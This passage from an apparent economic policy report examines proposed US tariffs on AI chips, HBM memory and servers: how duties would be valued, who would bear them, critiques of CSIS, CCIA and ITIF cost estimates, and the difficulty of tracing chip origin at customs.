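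A finished-chip duty taxes the designer's margin only if the designer sells the chip before it enters the United States. Nvidia normally does, because it sells boards and trays to the contract manufacturers that build servers. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their accelerators for their own data centres, so Epoch AI estimates their price from what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. If a Google accelerator also cost $6,400 to make, the duty would be $1,600 plus a quarter of the partner's margin. A finished-chip duty would therefore favour companies that design their own accelerators over companies that buy from Nvidia, while a part duty on HBM would treat both the same.

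The size of a content duty would depend on what CBP counted as a chip. If CBP treated each packaged accelerator as one chip, the duty on the same server would be $71,250. If it counted the dies and memory stacks inside each package at suppliers' prices, the duty would fall to under $9,000, even with the server's other chips included. If a proclamation taxed "the value of the semiconductor content" without specifying which method applied, importers and CBP would be left to dispute more than $60,000 per server.

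### Why a duty on HBM would raise little now

HBM looks like a promising thing to tax. Spending on components for American-designed AI chips rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI separately estimates that memory's share of component spending rose from 52 percent at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. The B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, 50 percent more than the B200.

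The world market for HBM was worth about $35 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If every stack had entered the United States as a separate article, a 25 percent duty would have raised about $8.75 billion.

In practice it would have raised a small fraction of that, because the stacks normally go to Taiwan for packaging. Miller shows that the United States recorded only $2.4 billion of chip imports of all kinds from Korea in 2024. A 25 percent duty on all of them would have raised at most $0.6 billion. The figure has probably grown since, because memory prices have risen sharply, but the United States still has few places to package HBM with AI chips. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* puts the American share of the world's chip assembly, testing and packaging capacity at under 3 percent.

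Chipmakers in Taiwan see their exposure the same way. Industry sources told 聯合新聞網, the site of Taiwan's United Daily News, that they ship mainly to assemblers. Unless the chips go directly to the United States for assembly, the assemblers' customers must work out the tariff on the finished goods.

A finished-chip duty without performance bands would apply to far more. A 25 percent duty on the $143.2 billion of processing units that Hsiao counts for the first half of 2026 would be about $36 billion. Actual revenue would be lower, because some of those units are ordinary servers and buyers would respond to the higher price. Even a third of that $36 billion would exceed a year's duty on all the HBM in the world.

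An HBM duty would cover more imports if companies packaged more accelerators in the United States, because the memory would then have to be imported separately. But the duty would make that packaging more expensive.

### The inverted tariff

An inverted tariff taxes imported parts more heavily than the finished article, so companies save money by finishing the article abroad. A duty on HBM imported as a part would create one for Blackwell accelerators, because they are above the January performance bands and owe nothing when they arrive finished.

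Suppose a plant in Arizona packages B200s from imported dies and HBM. By Epoch AI's estimates, it uses $3,800 of dies and memory for each good accelerator and loses another $1,000 worth in failed packages. A 25 percent duty on the $4,800 comes to $1,200. The packaging itself costs about $1,100, so the duty would more than double the cost of this step in the United States. A plant in Taiwan could send the same accelerator to Texas inside a server and owe nothing. If TSMC's Arizona plant supplied the dies, the packager would still owe about $900 in duty on the memory.

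Economists measure this with the effective rate of protection, which compares the duties on a product and its parts with the value that a domestic plant adds:

e = (t × P − s × M) / V

P is the value of the packaged accelerator at the plant, M is the cost of its dies and memory, and V is the value of the packaging, or P minus M. The duty on the finished accelerator is t and the duty on the parts is s. For the B200, M is $4,800, V is $1,100 and P is $5,900, excluding the board and power parts added later.

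| Duty on parts (s) | Duty on finished accelerators (t) | Effective protection for an American packager |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | −109% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0 | 25% | 134% |

A negative rate means the tariff penalises the domestic plant. If only the parts owe duty, the penalty is larger than the value the plant adds. Taxing parts and finished accelerators at the same rate removes the inversion, and taxing only finished accelerators gives the strongest incentive to package in the United States. The last two figures understate the protection if the finished accelerator enters at Nvidia's selling price, because P would then be far higher.

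To avoid a finished-chip duty, however, a company would have to both package the accelerator and build the server in the United States. If the accelerator goes to Mexico for assembly into a server, it comes back as part of a taxable article.

The problem also affects memory makers that invest in the United States. SK hynix plans to package HBM in West Lafayette, Indiana. Ma's *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (2026) includes a photograph of the plant still under construction in late August 2026. SK hynix has no American factory for memory dies, so the dies would presumably come from Korea and owe a duty on parts. If the finished stacks then went to Taiwan to join a processor, SK hynix would have paid American duty on memory that left the country again. A stack assembled in Korea and sent straight to Taiwan would owe no American duty.

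American customs law has two ordinary remedies for this, drawback and the foreign trade zone, where a factory can often choose to pay the rate for the finished product instead of the rate for its parts. The January proclamation, as printed in the Federal Register, denies both for the chips it taxes. If Trump copied those clauses into a parts duty on HBM, neither remedy would help the plant in Arizona or the one in Indiana.

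Other industries would face the same inversion. Miller observes that chips imported on their own mostly go into goods that American factories make, such as cars, medical devices and aircraft equipment. A modern car contains 1,000 to 3,000 chips, according to ITIF. Under a part duty, a carmaker would pay the duty on imported chips it installed in Michigan but not on the chips in a car it assembled in Mexico, although Trump's separate tariffs on cars might outweigh the difference.

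### American chips that come back as imports

A part duty would also apply to chips made in American factories but packaged abroad. Intel and Texas Instruments make chips mainly in the United States but package many of them in Costa Rica, Malaysia, Mexico and the Philippines. In Miller's 2024 data, Malaysia bought $7.8 billion of chips from the United States and sold it $9.6 billion, second only to Taiwan's $11.4 billion. Miller does not estimate what share of recorded imports are American chips coming back, but the two-way trade is hard to explain otherwise, since several of these countries make few chips of their own.

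Charging 25 percent on the full price of such a chip would mostly tax work done in the United States. One provision of the tariff schedule lets importers deduct the value of American components that a foreign plant has only assembled. The January proclamation keeps most such provisions for taxed chips, but it charges duty on the full value under the one that covers American metal articles processed abroad. Intel's bill under a part duty would depend heavily on whether the government allowed the deduction and whether CBP counted packaging as assembly.

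### Chips inside other imports

Miller argues that part duties would miss most of the foreign chips that Americans use. In 2024, the United States used about a quarter of the $627 billion of chips sold worldwide, or $156 billion, and made about $68 billion. It recorded only about $40 billion of chip imports, so Miller concludes that around $50 billion more entered inside other goods.

This estimate is probably too low, because it does not subtract the chips that the United States exported. ITIF's comments put chip imports at $62.8 billion in 2024, probably because they use a broader definition, and exports at $57.5 billion. By that count, trade in loose chips added only about $5 billion to American supply. The remaining gap between consumption and production, about $83 billion, must have been filled by chips that entered inside other products. That figure is net of the chips in American exports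 of cars and machinery, so a content duty would apply to a larger gross amount.

The AI boom has since enlarged the chip market. Deloitte expects AI chips for data centres to bring in close to $500 billion in 2026, up to roughly half of the industry's revenue, which implies total sales of about $1 trillion. If the United States still used a quarter of the world's chips and made 12 percent, the share ITIF gives for 2026, its net chip imports would be about $130 billion.

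Both assumptions are now probably too cautious. Miller based the American share of chip use on the country's share of world output, but American companies buy a larger share of AI accelerators than that. The 12 percent share also overstates the value of American production, since Taiwan makes most of the expensive chips. Imports of processing units, which reached $143.2 billion in the first half of 2026, point to a higher total too. If chips made up only half of that, they would be worth about $72 billion, more than Miller estimated for all hidden imports in a year.

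Miller favours a content duty, but only on chips made in China. A part duty on Chinese chips would achieve little, since most of them arrive inside phones, computers and appliances. A content duty on everyone's chips would raise costs for American manufacturers and punish countries such as Japan, Korea and Taiwan, which do not tax American chips. Miller's version would barely affect AI servers, because their accelerators come from Taiwan and their HBM mostly from Korea.

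His proposal targets the subsidies he considers the real distortion, but importers would have to know the origin of each chip inside a product as well as its value. Miller notes that Chinese chips also tend to be cheaper than average. A 50 percent duty on a 40-cent chip raises 20 cents, which may be less than it costs a manufacturer to trace the chip.

### The August 2026 reports on phase two

In late August 2026, Politico reported, citing eight people familiar with the discussions, that the Trump administration was considering a second round of chip tariffs that would also cover laptops, game consoles and data centre servers. The proposal would be the first American chip duty on ordinary consumer electronics. Avcioglu (2026), in *Trump administration weighs sweeping semiconductor tariffs*, added that officials were discussing a phase-in period and separate rates and quotas for individual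 countries, but had not settled on a rate. Companies could import some chips duty-free if they promised to produce in the United States.

The White House neither confirmed nor denied the details. The Business Times' *US weighs a new round of tariffs on semiconductors, Politico reports* quotes an official who called any reporting about unannounced tariffs "baseless speculation". Six days later, Lutnick confirmed that the administration was working on a "targeted" and "thoughtful" chip tariff, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). He said companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing, while others should expect to pay. His remarks support the outline of the Politico report but not its list of products.

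The January duty applies to the full value of a server that contains an H200. If phase two worked the same way, it would be a full-value duty on electronics, not a content duty. It is unclear from accounts of the Politico report which kind of duty officials had in mind.

For an AI server, a duty on the full value and a duty on the chips alone would raise nearly the same amount, as long as CBP values the chips at selling prices. The duty on the B200 server in the example would be $75,000 on the full value and $71,250 on the chips, a difference of 5 percent. That saving is too small to justify counting thousands of chips per rack. The difference is much larger for a laptop. If a $1,000 laptop contained $300 worth of chips, the duty would be $250 on the full value and $75 on the chips. A government that mainly wanted to tax AI hardware could therefore tax the full value of servers and avoid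 measuring their chip content.

The rate could also differ by country. Taiwan's government says it has secured a 15 percent ceiling on the duty for imports above its duty-free quota, with no other tariff added, according to 聯合新聞網. At 15 percent, the duty on the $300,000 server would be $45,000.

CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) estimates that a 25 percent duty would amount to a 15.6 percent tax on building data centres. According to Stan, the trade association multiplies the 25 percent rate by computing equipment's share of construction spending, 78 percent, and by the imported share of that equipment, 80 percent. The estimate assumes that CBP would charge the duty on the full value of the equipment. Under a part duty on HBM, the builder of the same data centre would owe almost nothing, because the memory would be imported already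 inside the servers.

USTR's proposed Section 301 tariffs exempt servers and personal computers but not game consoles, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*. A console from Vietnam could therefore face a duty of up to 35 percent on its full value, even if Trump never extends the chip tariff to consoles.

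## Who pays: chip designers, memory makers and data centres

CBP collects a duty from the importer, which is often the company that buys the server. That company may recover the money by demanding lower prices from its suppliers or charging its customers more. Economists call the final split the incidence of the tax. The cost of a broad chip tariff could be split among Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers, American designers such as Nvidia, and the companies that build American data centres.

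### How buyers and sellers share a duty

Whichever side finds it harder to change its plans bears more of a duty. The share that ends up in the buyer's price is called pass-through. For a competitive market, Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, give the standard formula:

ρ = 1 / (1 + εD / εS)

Here ρ is pass-through. The elasticity of demand, εD, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply, εS, is the percentage by which sellers cut their sales when the price they receive falls by 1 percent.

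Suppose a memory part costs $100 and the government adds a $10 duty. If the elasticity of demand (εD) is 0.5 and the elasticity of supply (εS) is 1.5, pass-through is 1 / (1 + 0.5/1.5), or 75 percent, so the buyer pays $107.50 and the seller keeps $97.50. If the two elasticities are swapped, pass-through is 25 percent, so the buyer pays $102.50 and the seller keeps $92.50.

The formula assumes that no company can set the market price. Weyl and Fabinger show that a monopolist's pass-through also depends on the curvature of demand, meaning whether buyers drop out faster or slower as the price rises. The monopolist and its buyers together lose more than the duty raises in revenue, because a monopolist already sells less than a competitive market would and the duty cuts sales further.

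### What earlier tariffs did to prices

Most studies of recent American tariffs find that importers paid nearly all of the cost. Gopinath and Neiman (2025), in *The Incidence of Tariffs*, compared price changes with the duties actually charged on each product from each country, and estimate that pass-through to import prices was 80 percent for the 2018-2019 tariffs and 94 percent for those of 2025. The 2025 figure covers only the first months, and exporters may have cut prices later. The New York Fed estimates that the American share was 94 percent from January to August and fell to 86 percent in November, according to KSL's *NY Fed report says Americans pay for almost all of Trump's tariffs*.

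The trade economist Caroline Freund gave more weight to products with more trade and reached a very different result, that foreign exporters absorbed 47 percent of the 2025 tariffs. Durante and York point out in *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated* that some of the apparent price cuts may reflect importers switching to cheaper varieties. They also note that trade data record the exporting country, not the owner, so a "foreign exporter" may be an American company.

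The evidence on chips themselves is thin. Gopinath and Neiman calculate pass-through of 134 percent for semiconductors and electronic components, as if suppliers had raised their prices in response to the duty. But exemptions kept the increase in the actual duty to 7 percentage points, so full pass-through plus a price rise of about 2.4 percent for another reason, such as AI demand, would produce the same figure.

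### Designers with high margins

Nvidia's wide margin gives it room to absorb a duty, but whether it would do so depends on its customers. The B200 costs about $6,400 to produce and sells for about $35,000. If a 25 percent duty applied to that price and Nvidia kept the price the same, the buyer would pay about $43,750.

Two demand curves that both fit today's price and cost imply very different splits of the duty between Nvidia and its buyers. If each 1 percent rise in price reduces sales by the same percentage, Nvidia's most profitable choice is to keep its price at $35,000. Buyers then pay the whole $8,750 duty, and sales fall by about 24 percent. If each extra dollar reduces sales by the same number of chips, Nvidia does best by cutting its price to $28,640. The buyer's total, including $7,160 of duty, rises by $800, and Nvidia absorbs 89 percent of the duty.

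Nvidia can absorb so much in the second case because a percentage duty takes the same fraction of every dollar the buyer spends. For a monopolist, that works like a tax on profit combined with a 25 percent rise in production cost, which adds only $1,600 per chip. Nobody outside Nvidia knows which demand curve is more accurate.

*Pass-through with Price Dispersion* (Albrecht and Whitmeyer, 2026) models markets in which each buyer compares only some of the sellers. Sellers considered by more buyers charge higher prices and, unless demand is very convex, pass on less of a cost increase. Nearly every buyer of AI accelerators considers Nvidia, so the result suggests that Nvidia would absorb more of a tariff than its rivals would. However, the model assumes identical products, and accelerators differ in software and speed.

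Scarcity makes it more likely that American buyers will pay most of the duty. Nvidia has no reason to accept $28,640 from a buyer in Texas if a buyer in Canada will pay $35,000 for the same chip. It would absorb most of the duty only if customers elsewhere could not take the chips that Americans stopped buying.

If Nvidia cut its price, the cost would fall on an American company and its shareholders, but trade statistics would show a price cut on goods from Taiwan, which looks like a foreign concession. Google and Amazon have no seller like Nvidia to share a duty on their own accelerators. They could only pass the cost to their cloud customers or press their manufacturing partners for lower prices.

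### Memory makers in a shortage

Memory prices rose so quickly in 2026 that any duty would fall on a market with very little spare supply. The world's DRAM makers had revenue of $53.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), and more than $192 billion three quarters later, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). American cloud companies added orders as prices climbed, so their demand does not seem very sensitive to price.

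Long-term contracts now cover much of the market, and Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, describes agreements lasting three to five years. According to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026), a Chinese-language report of TrendForce's figures, price ceilings in such contracts apply to nearly half of purchases. A ceiling limits what the memory maker can charge but does not oblige it to pay the customer's import duty, so unless the contract provides otherwise, the importer would owe the duty until the parties renegotiate. TrendForce (2026) expects further price increases to fall mainly on buyers without contracts and on extra orders outside the contracts.

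HBM prices have moved differently because suppliers fix them for a year at a time. By spring 2026 HBM had become less profitable than some ordinary server memory, according to TrendForce analysis in Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026), and suppliers were pressing for higher prices in 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a 2027 range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. Epoch AI used $14 to $17 per gigabyte for the memory in a B200. At the 2027 prices, the HBM4 in an accelerator with 288 gigabytes would cost $6,900 to $12,700, and a 25 percent duty on it would be $1,700 to $3,200.

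Memory makers would have two ways to avoid absorbing a duty on HBM alone. They could use the same production capacity for ordinary DRAM, or sell the HBM in another country. The second option matters a great deal for a tariff that only one country charges. If world output cannot change in the short run, the elasticity of supply to the United States is

εS = εO × (1 − s) / s

where s is the American share of purchases and εO is the elasticity of demand in other countries. The table assumes that εO is 1 and American demand elasticity is 0.5. The shares are illustrative, though 69 percent matches the American share of SK hynix's revenue.

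| Goods taxed | American share of purchases | Elasticity of supply to the US | Share of duty paid by American buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM for American packaging plants only | 5% | 19 | 97% |
| All memory for American customers | 69% | 0.45 | 47% |

A duty on HBM imported as a separate part would fall almost entirely on American packagers, because suppliers could sell those few stacks to Taiwan instead. A duty on all memory for American customers would cost suppliers much more, because buyers elsewhere could not easily replace American demand.

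In late 2026, some Chinese cloud companies reduced their planned memory purchases, and American companies bought most of the server DRAM they no longer wanted but not all of the storage, according to People News' *DRAM漲價恐提前反轉 為何阿里巴巴、騰訊成變數？* (2026). If American companies cut back, suppliers would have to find other buyers for a much larger volume.

The same article reports TrendForce's forecast that contract prices will start falling in the first quarter of 2028, or a quarter earlier if demand weakens. By then the memory makers will have new plants that they cannot profitably leave idle, so they would probably absorb more of a duty to keep the plants running. If a tariff starts in 2027, American buyers could bear most of it at first and Korean suppliers more of it later.

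### CSIS's four scenarios

The CSIS brief on data centres estimates how much a tariff would add to the cost of a $2.7 trillion American buildout through 2030. CCIA, the trade association for large technology companies, helped fund the brief. CCIA's own estimate, discussed below, draws on CSIS's work, so the two estimates are not independent.

CSIS estimates that chips account for about 54 cents of every dollar of data centre spending, or $1.44 trillion. It then considers a tariff on all chips and products containing them (A), one that exempts loose chips (B), one that exempts Taiwan (C), and one that exempts companies with plants in the United States (D). In each case it assumes that buyers pay the full duty and do not change their purchases.

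Two of the calculations contain errors. In scenario A, CSIS says that the United States imports 60 percent of its chips, but adds the full $1.44 trillion at a 100 percent rate. In scenario C, it subtracts Taiwan's 44.2 percent share from that 60 percent to get 15.8 percent, but then applies double that, 31.6 percent, to a chip total of $1.2 trillion. The table uses CSIS's stated shares and $1.44 trillion throughout.

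| Scenario | CSIS, 100% rate | Recomputed, 100% rate | Recomputed, 25% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all chips and products with chips | $1,440 billion | $864 billion | $216 billion |
| B: loose chips exempt | about 20% below A | $691 billion | $173 billion |
| C: Taiwan exempt | $379 billion | $228 billion | $57 billion |
| D: companies with US plants exempt | minimal | minimal | minimal |

A 25 percent tariff adds 8 percent to the cost of the buildout in scenario A, compared with 13 percent if it applied to every chip. The higher figure may still be more accurate, because the 60 percent share is an average for all kinds of chips, while CCIA cites census data showing that the United States imports more than 95 percent of its servers. Applying 95 percent to scenario A gives $342 billion.

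Scenario C could cost much less than even the corrected figure. If a tariff on whole servers applied CBP's ruling that Pegatron's rack was a product of Taiwan, exempting Taiwan would also exempt the Korean memory inside.

CSIS's figure for the chip share is probably out of date as well. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash memory alone will take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. If so, chips of all kinds make up well over 54 percent.

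### CCIA's estimate of lost investment

CCIA assumed that operators would pay all of the 15.6 percent tax it calculated on building a data centre. In October, it estimated that $900 billion of planned investment was at risk from 2027 to 2031, or about $180 billion a year. That estimate also covered possible Section 301 tariffs, but USTR has since proposed to exempt servers from them.

The assumed response of investment matters far more than the imported share of computing equipment, which Stan considers the most influential assumption. CCIA puts that share at 80 percent, the middle of a 70 to 90 percent range, and the tax varies only between 13.7 and 17.6 percent across that range.

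CCIA set that response in June by assuming what share of their plans three groups would cancel, delay or move: 10 percent for large cloud companies, which account for 60 percent of the spending; 40 percent for independent developers, which account for 30 percent; and 20 percent for everyone else. The weighted average is 20 percent, which means that investment falls by about 1.3 percent for each 1 percent rise in cost. CCIA chose the three percentages by judgement rather than estimating them from past investment.

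The table shows the results for other responses. The results assume that the October estimate kept the 20 percent average, which implies planned spending of $4.5 trillion.

| Fall in investment for each 1% rise in cost | Lost per year if operators pay the full duty | Lost per year if suppliers absorb half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $35 billion | $18 billion |
| 0.5% | $70 billion | $35 billion |
| 1% | $140 billion | $70 billion |
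| 1.3% (CCIA) | $180 billion | $90 billion |

CCIA's argument is strongest for the independent developers, who borrow heavily. Suppose a developer borrows 70 percent of the cost of a $1 billion project at 8 percent interest, the project must pay for itself in five years, and shareholders expect a 15 percent return. If the cost then rises by 15.6 percent, the shareholders put in $347 million and get back only $311 million. The developer could restore their return by raising its rental prices by 15.6 percent. Some increase seems likely, because computing power is scarce and other American developers would face the same duty, but customers could rent from data centres abroad.

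If projects fail once a large tariff has used up their profit margin, small tariffs should do proportionally less damage. CCIA's alternative scenarios imply that they do more. At a 10 percent tariff rate, its figures imply that investment falls by 1.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in cost. With the same rate and an exemption for servers, investment falls by about 1.9 percent.

CCIA's step from lost investment to lost GDP is weaker still. It counts each dollar of lost investment as a dollar of lost GDP, partly by including the margins that American designers earn on chips made abroad. But Nvidia keeps its margin when a customer builds in Canada instead of Ohio. CCIA also leaves out the benefit of the revenue, although on its own assumptions the government would collect about $112 billion a year from the projects that went ahead.

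American Action Forum's *A Semi-semiconductor Tariff* gives a lower estimate of the cost. It starts from $241 billion of annual imports of chips and related parts and finds that a flat 25 percent duty would cost Americans about $31 billion a year. Trade agreements that cap the rate at 15 percent for several partners, and a duty-free allowance for Taiwan, help cut this to $10 billion, and exemptions could reduce it to $4 billion. But the paper assumes that most imports from Mexico would enter duty-free under the USMCA. The January duty has no such exemption, and Mexico supplies about a third of American server imports.

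### ITIF's estimate of lost GDP

ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) estimates that a 25 percent tariff on all chips would lower GDP per person by $170 in the first year and by a cumulative $4,825 by the tenth.

ITIF estimates that a 22.6 percentage point rise in the average tariff would reduce GDP by 0.19 percent, or about $58 billion. It treats the rise as a 22.6 percent increase in the price of information technology and assumes that purchases fall by 1.15 percent for each 1 percent increase in price. On $48.1 billion of chip imports, that removes $12.5 billion of purchases, or 3.2 percent of a $396 billion stock of technology equipment. To get the GDP loss, ITIF multiplies 3.2 percent by 0.06, the effect of technology capital on output in an earlier study.

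By this estimate, buying $12.5 billion less equipment costs the country $58 billion of output in the same year, or $4.65 for every dollar not spent. No ordinary investment earns that much. The estimate is so high mainly because ITIF applies the percentage loss to the GDP of the whole country, although its $396 billion figure for the stock covers manufacturing alone. ITIF also says that investment by the five largest cloud companies is on track to reach $1 trillion by 2027, far more than its figure for the entire stock. With a stock ten times as large, the first-year loss would be $17 per person.

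ITIF's import figure, by contrast, is too low because it covers only loose chips and leaves out the much larger imports of servers. ITIF's estimate of the loss is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a tariff on servers, and the true loss could be larger or smaller.

### Whether computing capacity would move abroad

CCIA names Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries and the Gulf as likely places for companies to build data centres to avoid the duty, since the large cloud companies already have sites there.

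The duty would be large compared with other costs that vary by location. On a $300,000 server with eight accelerators, it would be $75,000. If the accelerators were H200s, the server and its cooling would draw about 11 kilowatts, and five years of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $39,000. The extra cost of electricity abroad would not exceed the duty unless the price there was above about 23 cents per kilowatt-hour. Companies responded quickly to smaller differences in 2025. Gopinath and Neiman found that laptops from Vietnam and Taiwan, which faced no higher tariffs, gained American market share from competitors that did.

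Relocating a data centre is harder than redirecting a laptop order because operators need a site, a grid connection and permits, which take years to arrange. Customers of a trained model may want its servers nearby or within their own country. Training a model depends much less on location, so it would probably move first.

Export controls make some alternative locations harder to use. BIS's November rule requires licences for chips bound for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, or sets reporting conditions if the buyer is American-owned. The five do not include Canada, Ireland or the Nordic countries, so the duty would push operators towards places where American export controls are lightest.

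Relocation also changes who bears the cost. Nvidia would still sell the chip, SK hynix would still sell the memory, and the cloud company would still have its computing power. The losses would fall on those in the United States who cannot move, such as construction workers, electricity suppliers and local governments that expected the tax revenue. CBP would collect no tariffs on servers that went elsewhere. Relocation is most likely during a shortage, because foreign buyers and sites can readily use accelerators that do not go to the United States.

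### The case for a tariff

The Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's Chip-for-Chip Tariff Policy* makes the fullest argument for a tariff. The coalition, which campaigns for American manufacturers, supports a 100 percent duty on companies that import more chips than they make in the United States, including chips inside other products. It expects $230 billion in revenue and $153 billion in private investment over five years. It also proposed an IEEPA tariff on the rest of each product's value, but the Supreme Court's ruling has since made that impossible.

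Raising revenue through the tariff would have economic costs, as other taxes do. ITIF (2025) estimated that a 25 percent tariff would raise only $21 billion over ten years, while slower growth would reduce other tax receipts by $186 billion. That revenue figure looks much too low. ITIF's 2026 model leaves about $35.6 billion of imports after the first year's fall, and a 25 percent tariff on that would raise nearly $9 billion in one year. The coalition's $230 billion estimate has a different weakness, because companies that build enough American capacity pay no duty, so the more investment the policy produces, the less revenue it raises.

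A large buyer can also force foreign suppliers to lower their prices, and Freund's 47 percent estimate suggests that the 2025 tariffs did so to some extent. The United States buys an unusually large share of AI hardware, which strengthens the argument that it can push suppliers' prices down. Freund cautions that the finding does not make the tariffs a success overall, since it leaves out lost trade and the risk of retaliation.

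The coalition's argument about investment is stronger than its critics allow, at least for a duty on finished accelerators. CSIS reports that TSMC's production cost per chip is 50 percent higher in Arizona than in Taiwan. If every step in making a B200 cost 50 percent more in the United States, the chip would cost about $3,200 more to make, far less than the $8,750 duty on an imported one. A company that could make the whole accelerator and its server in the United States would have good reason to do so.

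CSIS says that American chip plants take more than three years on average to go from permitting to first production, and that the country could make nearly 30 percent of the world's advanced logic chips by 2032. Until then, a tariff would mostly raise costs and revenue. The coalition said in 2025 that existing American plants were short of orders, but the memory shortage has since given Micron more demand than it can meet. ITIF would rather extend the 35 percent tax credit for building chip plants, which is due to expire at the end of 2026. A tax credit lowers the cost of American production without raising the price of imported servers, but taxpayers fund it.

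Tariffs can also raise the price of American goods that compete with the taxed imports. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026), in *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices*, found this effect for the 2025 tariffs. Micron could therefore charge more for memory made in its American plants if its Korean rivals faced a duty. The higher price would encourage domestic production, but data centres would pay more for American memory as well as for imports.

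The cost estimates from CCIA, CSIS and ITIF leave out the benefit of depending less on Taiwan. A company saves money by buying Taiwanese chips, but if China cut off the island, much of the damage would fall on others. This gives the government a reason to make companies pay for the risk.

Suppose that losing Taiwan's chips would cost the United States $2 trillion, and that a tariff would eventually halve the loss. If the tariff cost the economy $35 billion a year, it would be worthwhile if the yearly chance of a cut-off were above 3.5 percent. At $180 billion a year, the chance would have to be above 18 percent. The figures for Taiwan are invented, but the comparison shows why the case for a tariff depends so much on the size of the investment response.

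## Measuring chip content and end use at the border

A duty on a product's chip content and a duty on its full value would raise nearly the same amount from an AI server but very different amounts from laptops, cars and appliances. For those goods, a content duty would depend on information that CBP does not collect. The importer would have to list every chip in the product with its value and origin. CBP would also need a rule for determining the origin of chips fabricated in one country and packaged in another.

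### The chips in one server

A server with eight B200 accelerators also holds two general-purpose processors, 2 terabytes of memory and hundreds of small chips that manage power, timing and data traffic. The table uses illustrative prices and assumes 32 memory modules with 40 chips each.

| Chips | Number | Value | Fabricated in | Packaged in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 8 | $280,000 | Taiwan, with Korean HBM | Taiwan |
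| Processors | 2 | $20,000 | United States | Malaysia |
| Memory chips | 1,280 | $40,000 | Korea or China | Korea or China |
| Small chips | 500 | $1,000 | Many countries | Many countries |
| Total | 1,790 | $341,000 | | |

A 25 percent content duty would come to $85,250, including $70,000 for the accelerators. The small chips would add only $250, though they make up more than a quarter of the list.

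The importer's invoice shows one price for the whole server. The company that assembled it knows what it paid for the processors, but it bought the memory as modules and the accelerators already mounted on a board. For the small chips, it may have only the price of a motherboard that another company built. An importer that only bought the server has none of these figures and must ask the assembler, which may not want a customer to see its costs.

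When U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began taxing copper in 2025, it had to decide how to value the copper content of imports. Its *Section 232 Import Duties on Copper and Copper Derivative Products* (2025) defined the value as the price the buyer of the copper paid the seller. For a server, that definition could mean either the price Nvidia paid a memory maker for HBM or the price the server maker paid Nvidia for accelerators containing that HBM. A chip proclamation would have to say which sale counts, since the choice changes the duty on this server by more than $60,000.

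### Where a chip comes from

CBP usually determines a chip's origin by substantial transformation, a test that could point to either fabrication or packaging. *Country of Origin vs. Country of Diffusion*, published by the supply-chain data vendor Z2Data, says customers reported that CBP sometimes used the country of diffusion, where the foundry processed the wafer. Z2Data knew of no official change, so this evidence is anecdotal. China has openly adopted the fabrication rule, which exposed chips from the American plants of Intel, Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries to a 125 percent Chinese duty in the 2025 tariff dispute.

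If packaging determines origin, the two processors in the example are Malaysian, and the importer owes $5,000 at 25 percent. If fabrication determines it, they are American, and the importer might owe nothing.

An accelerator's origin is harder to determine, because a B200 with logic dies from TSMC's Arizona plant would combine American logic, Korean memory and Taiwanese packaging. A rule could assign the whole package to one of these countries or divide its value among them. Dividing the value would require data on Nvidia's supplier costs, and most of the price still couldn't be assigned to a place of fabrication, because it pays for design, software and profit.

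Ownership also makes it harder to decide what counts as a "Chinese chip." In testimony that the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats published as *Foundational Chips*, Chris Miller asked whether the term should include chips that a Western company makes in China, or chips made in a Western plant and packaged in a Chinese one. The same question applies to the DRAM that SK hynix makes in Wuxi.

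The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, which covers chips made with older processes, draws on a survey of 97 companies that build chips into their products and have combined revenue of nearly $3 trillion. Products accounting for 66 percent of sales contained, or probably contained, a chip from a Chinese-owned foundry. Including foreign-owned plants in China raised the figure to 84 percent.

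Forty-four percent of these companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries, 38 percent said their products did, and 17 percent said they did not. Only about a third had full or fairly high confidence in what they knew about the chips in their products. For products used by the defence industry that were known or expected to contain Chinese chips, respondents could name the foundry in just 23 percent of cases.

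The Bureau of Industry and Security found that sellers of electronics generally do not pass on the foundry's name, many companies buy through distributors, and some suppliers treat component details as trade secrets. It also found that taking a product apart often does not reveal the factory, because the markings may identify only the chip's designer. Customs and Border Protection could therefore inspect a chip and still be unable to check the importer's statement about where it was fabricated.

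When companies don't know where a chip was made, it is usually a cheap one. Server makers know where Nvidia's accelerators come from. Companies have also had reason to improve their records since BIS sent out its survey in January 2024, but an origin rule that worked for accelerators could still fail for products such as washing machines.

### Chinese chips inside other goods

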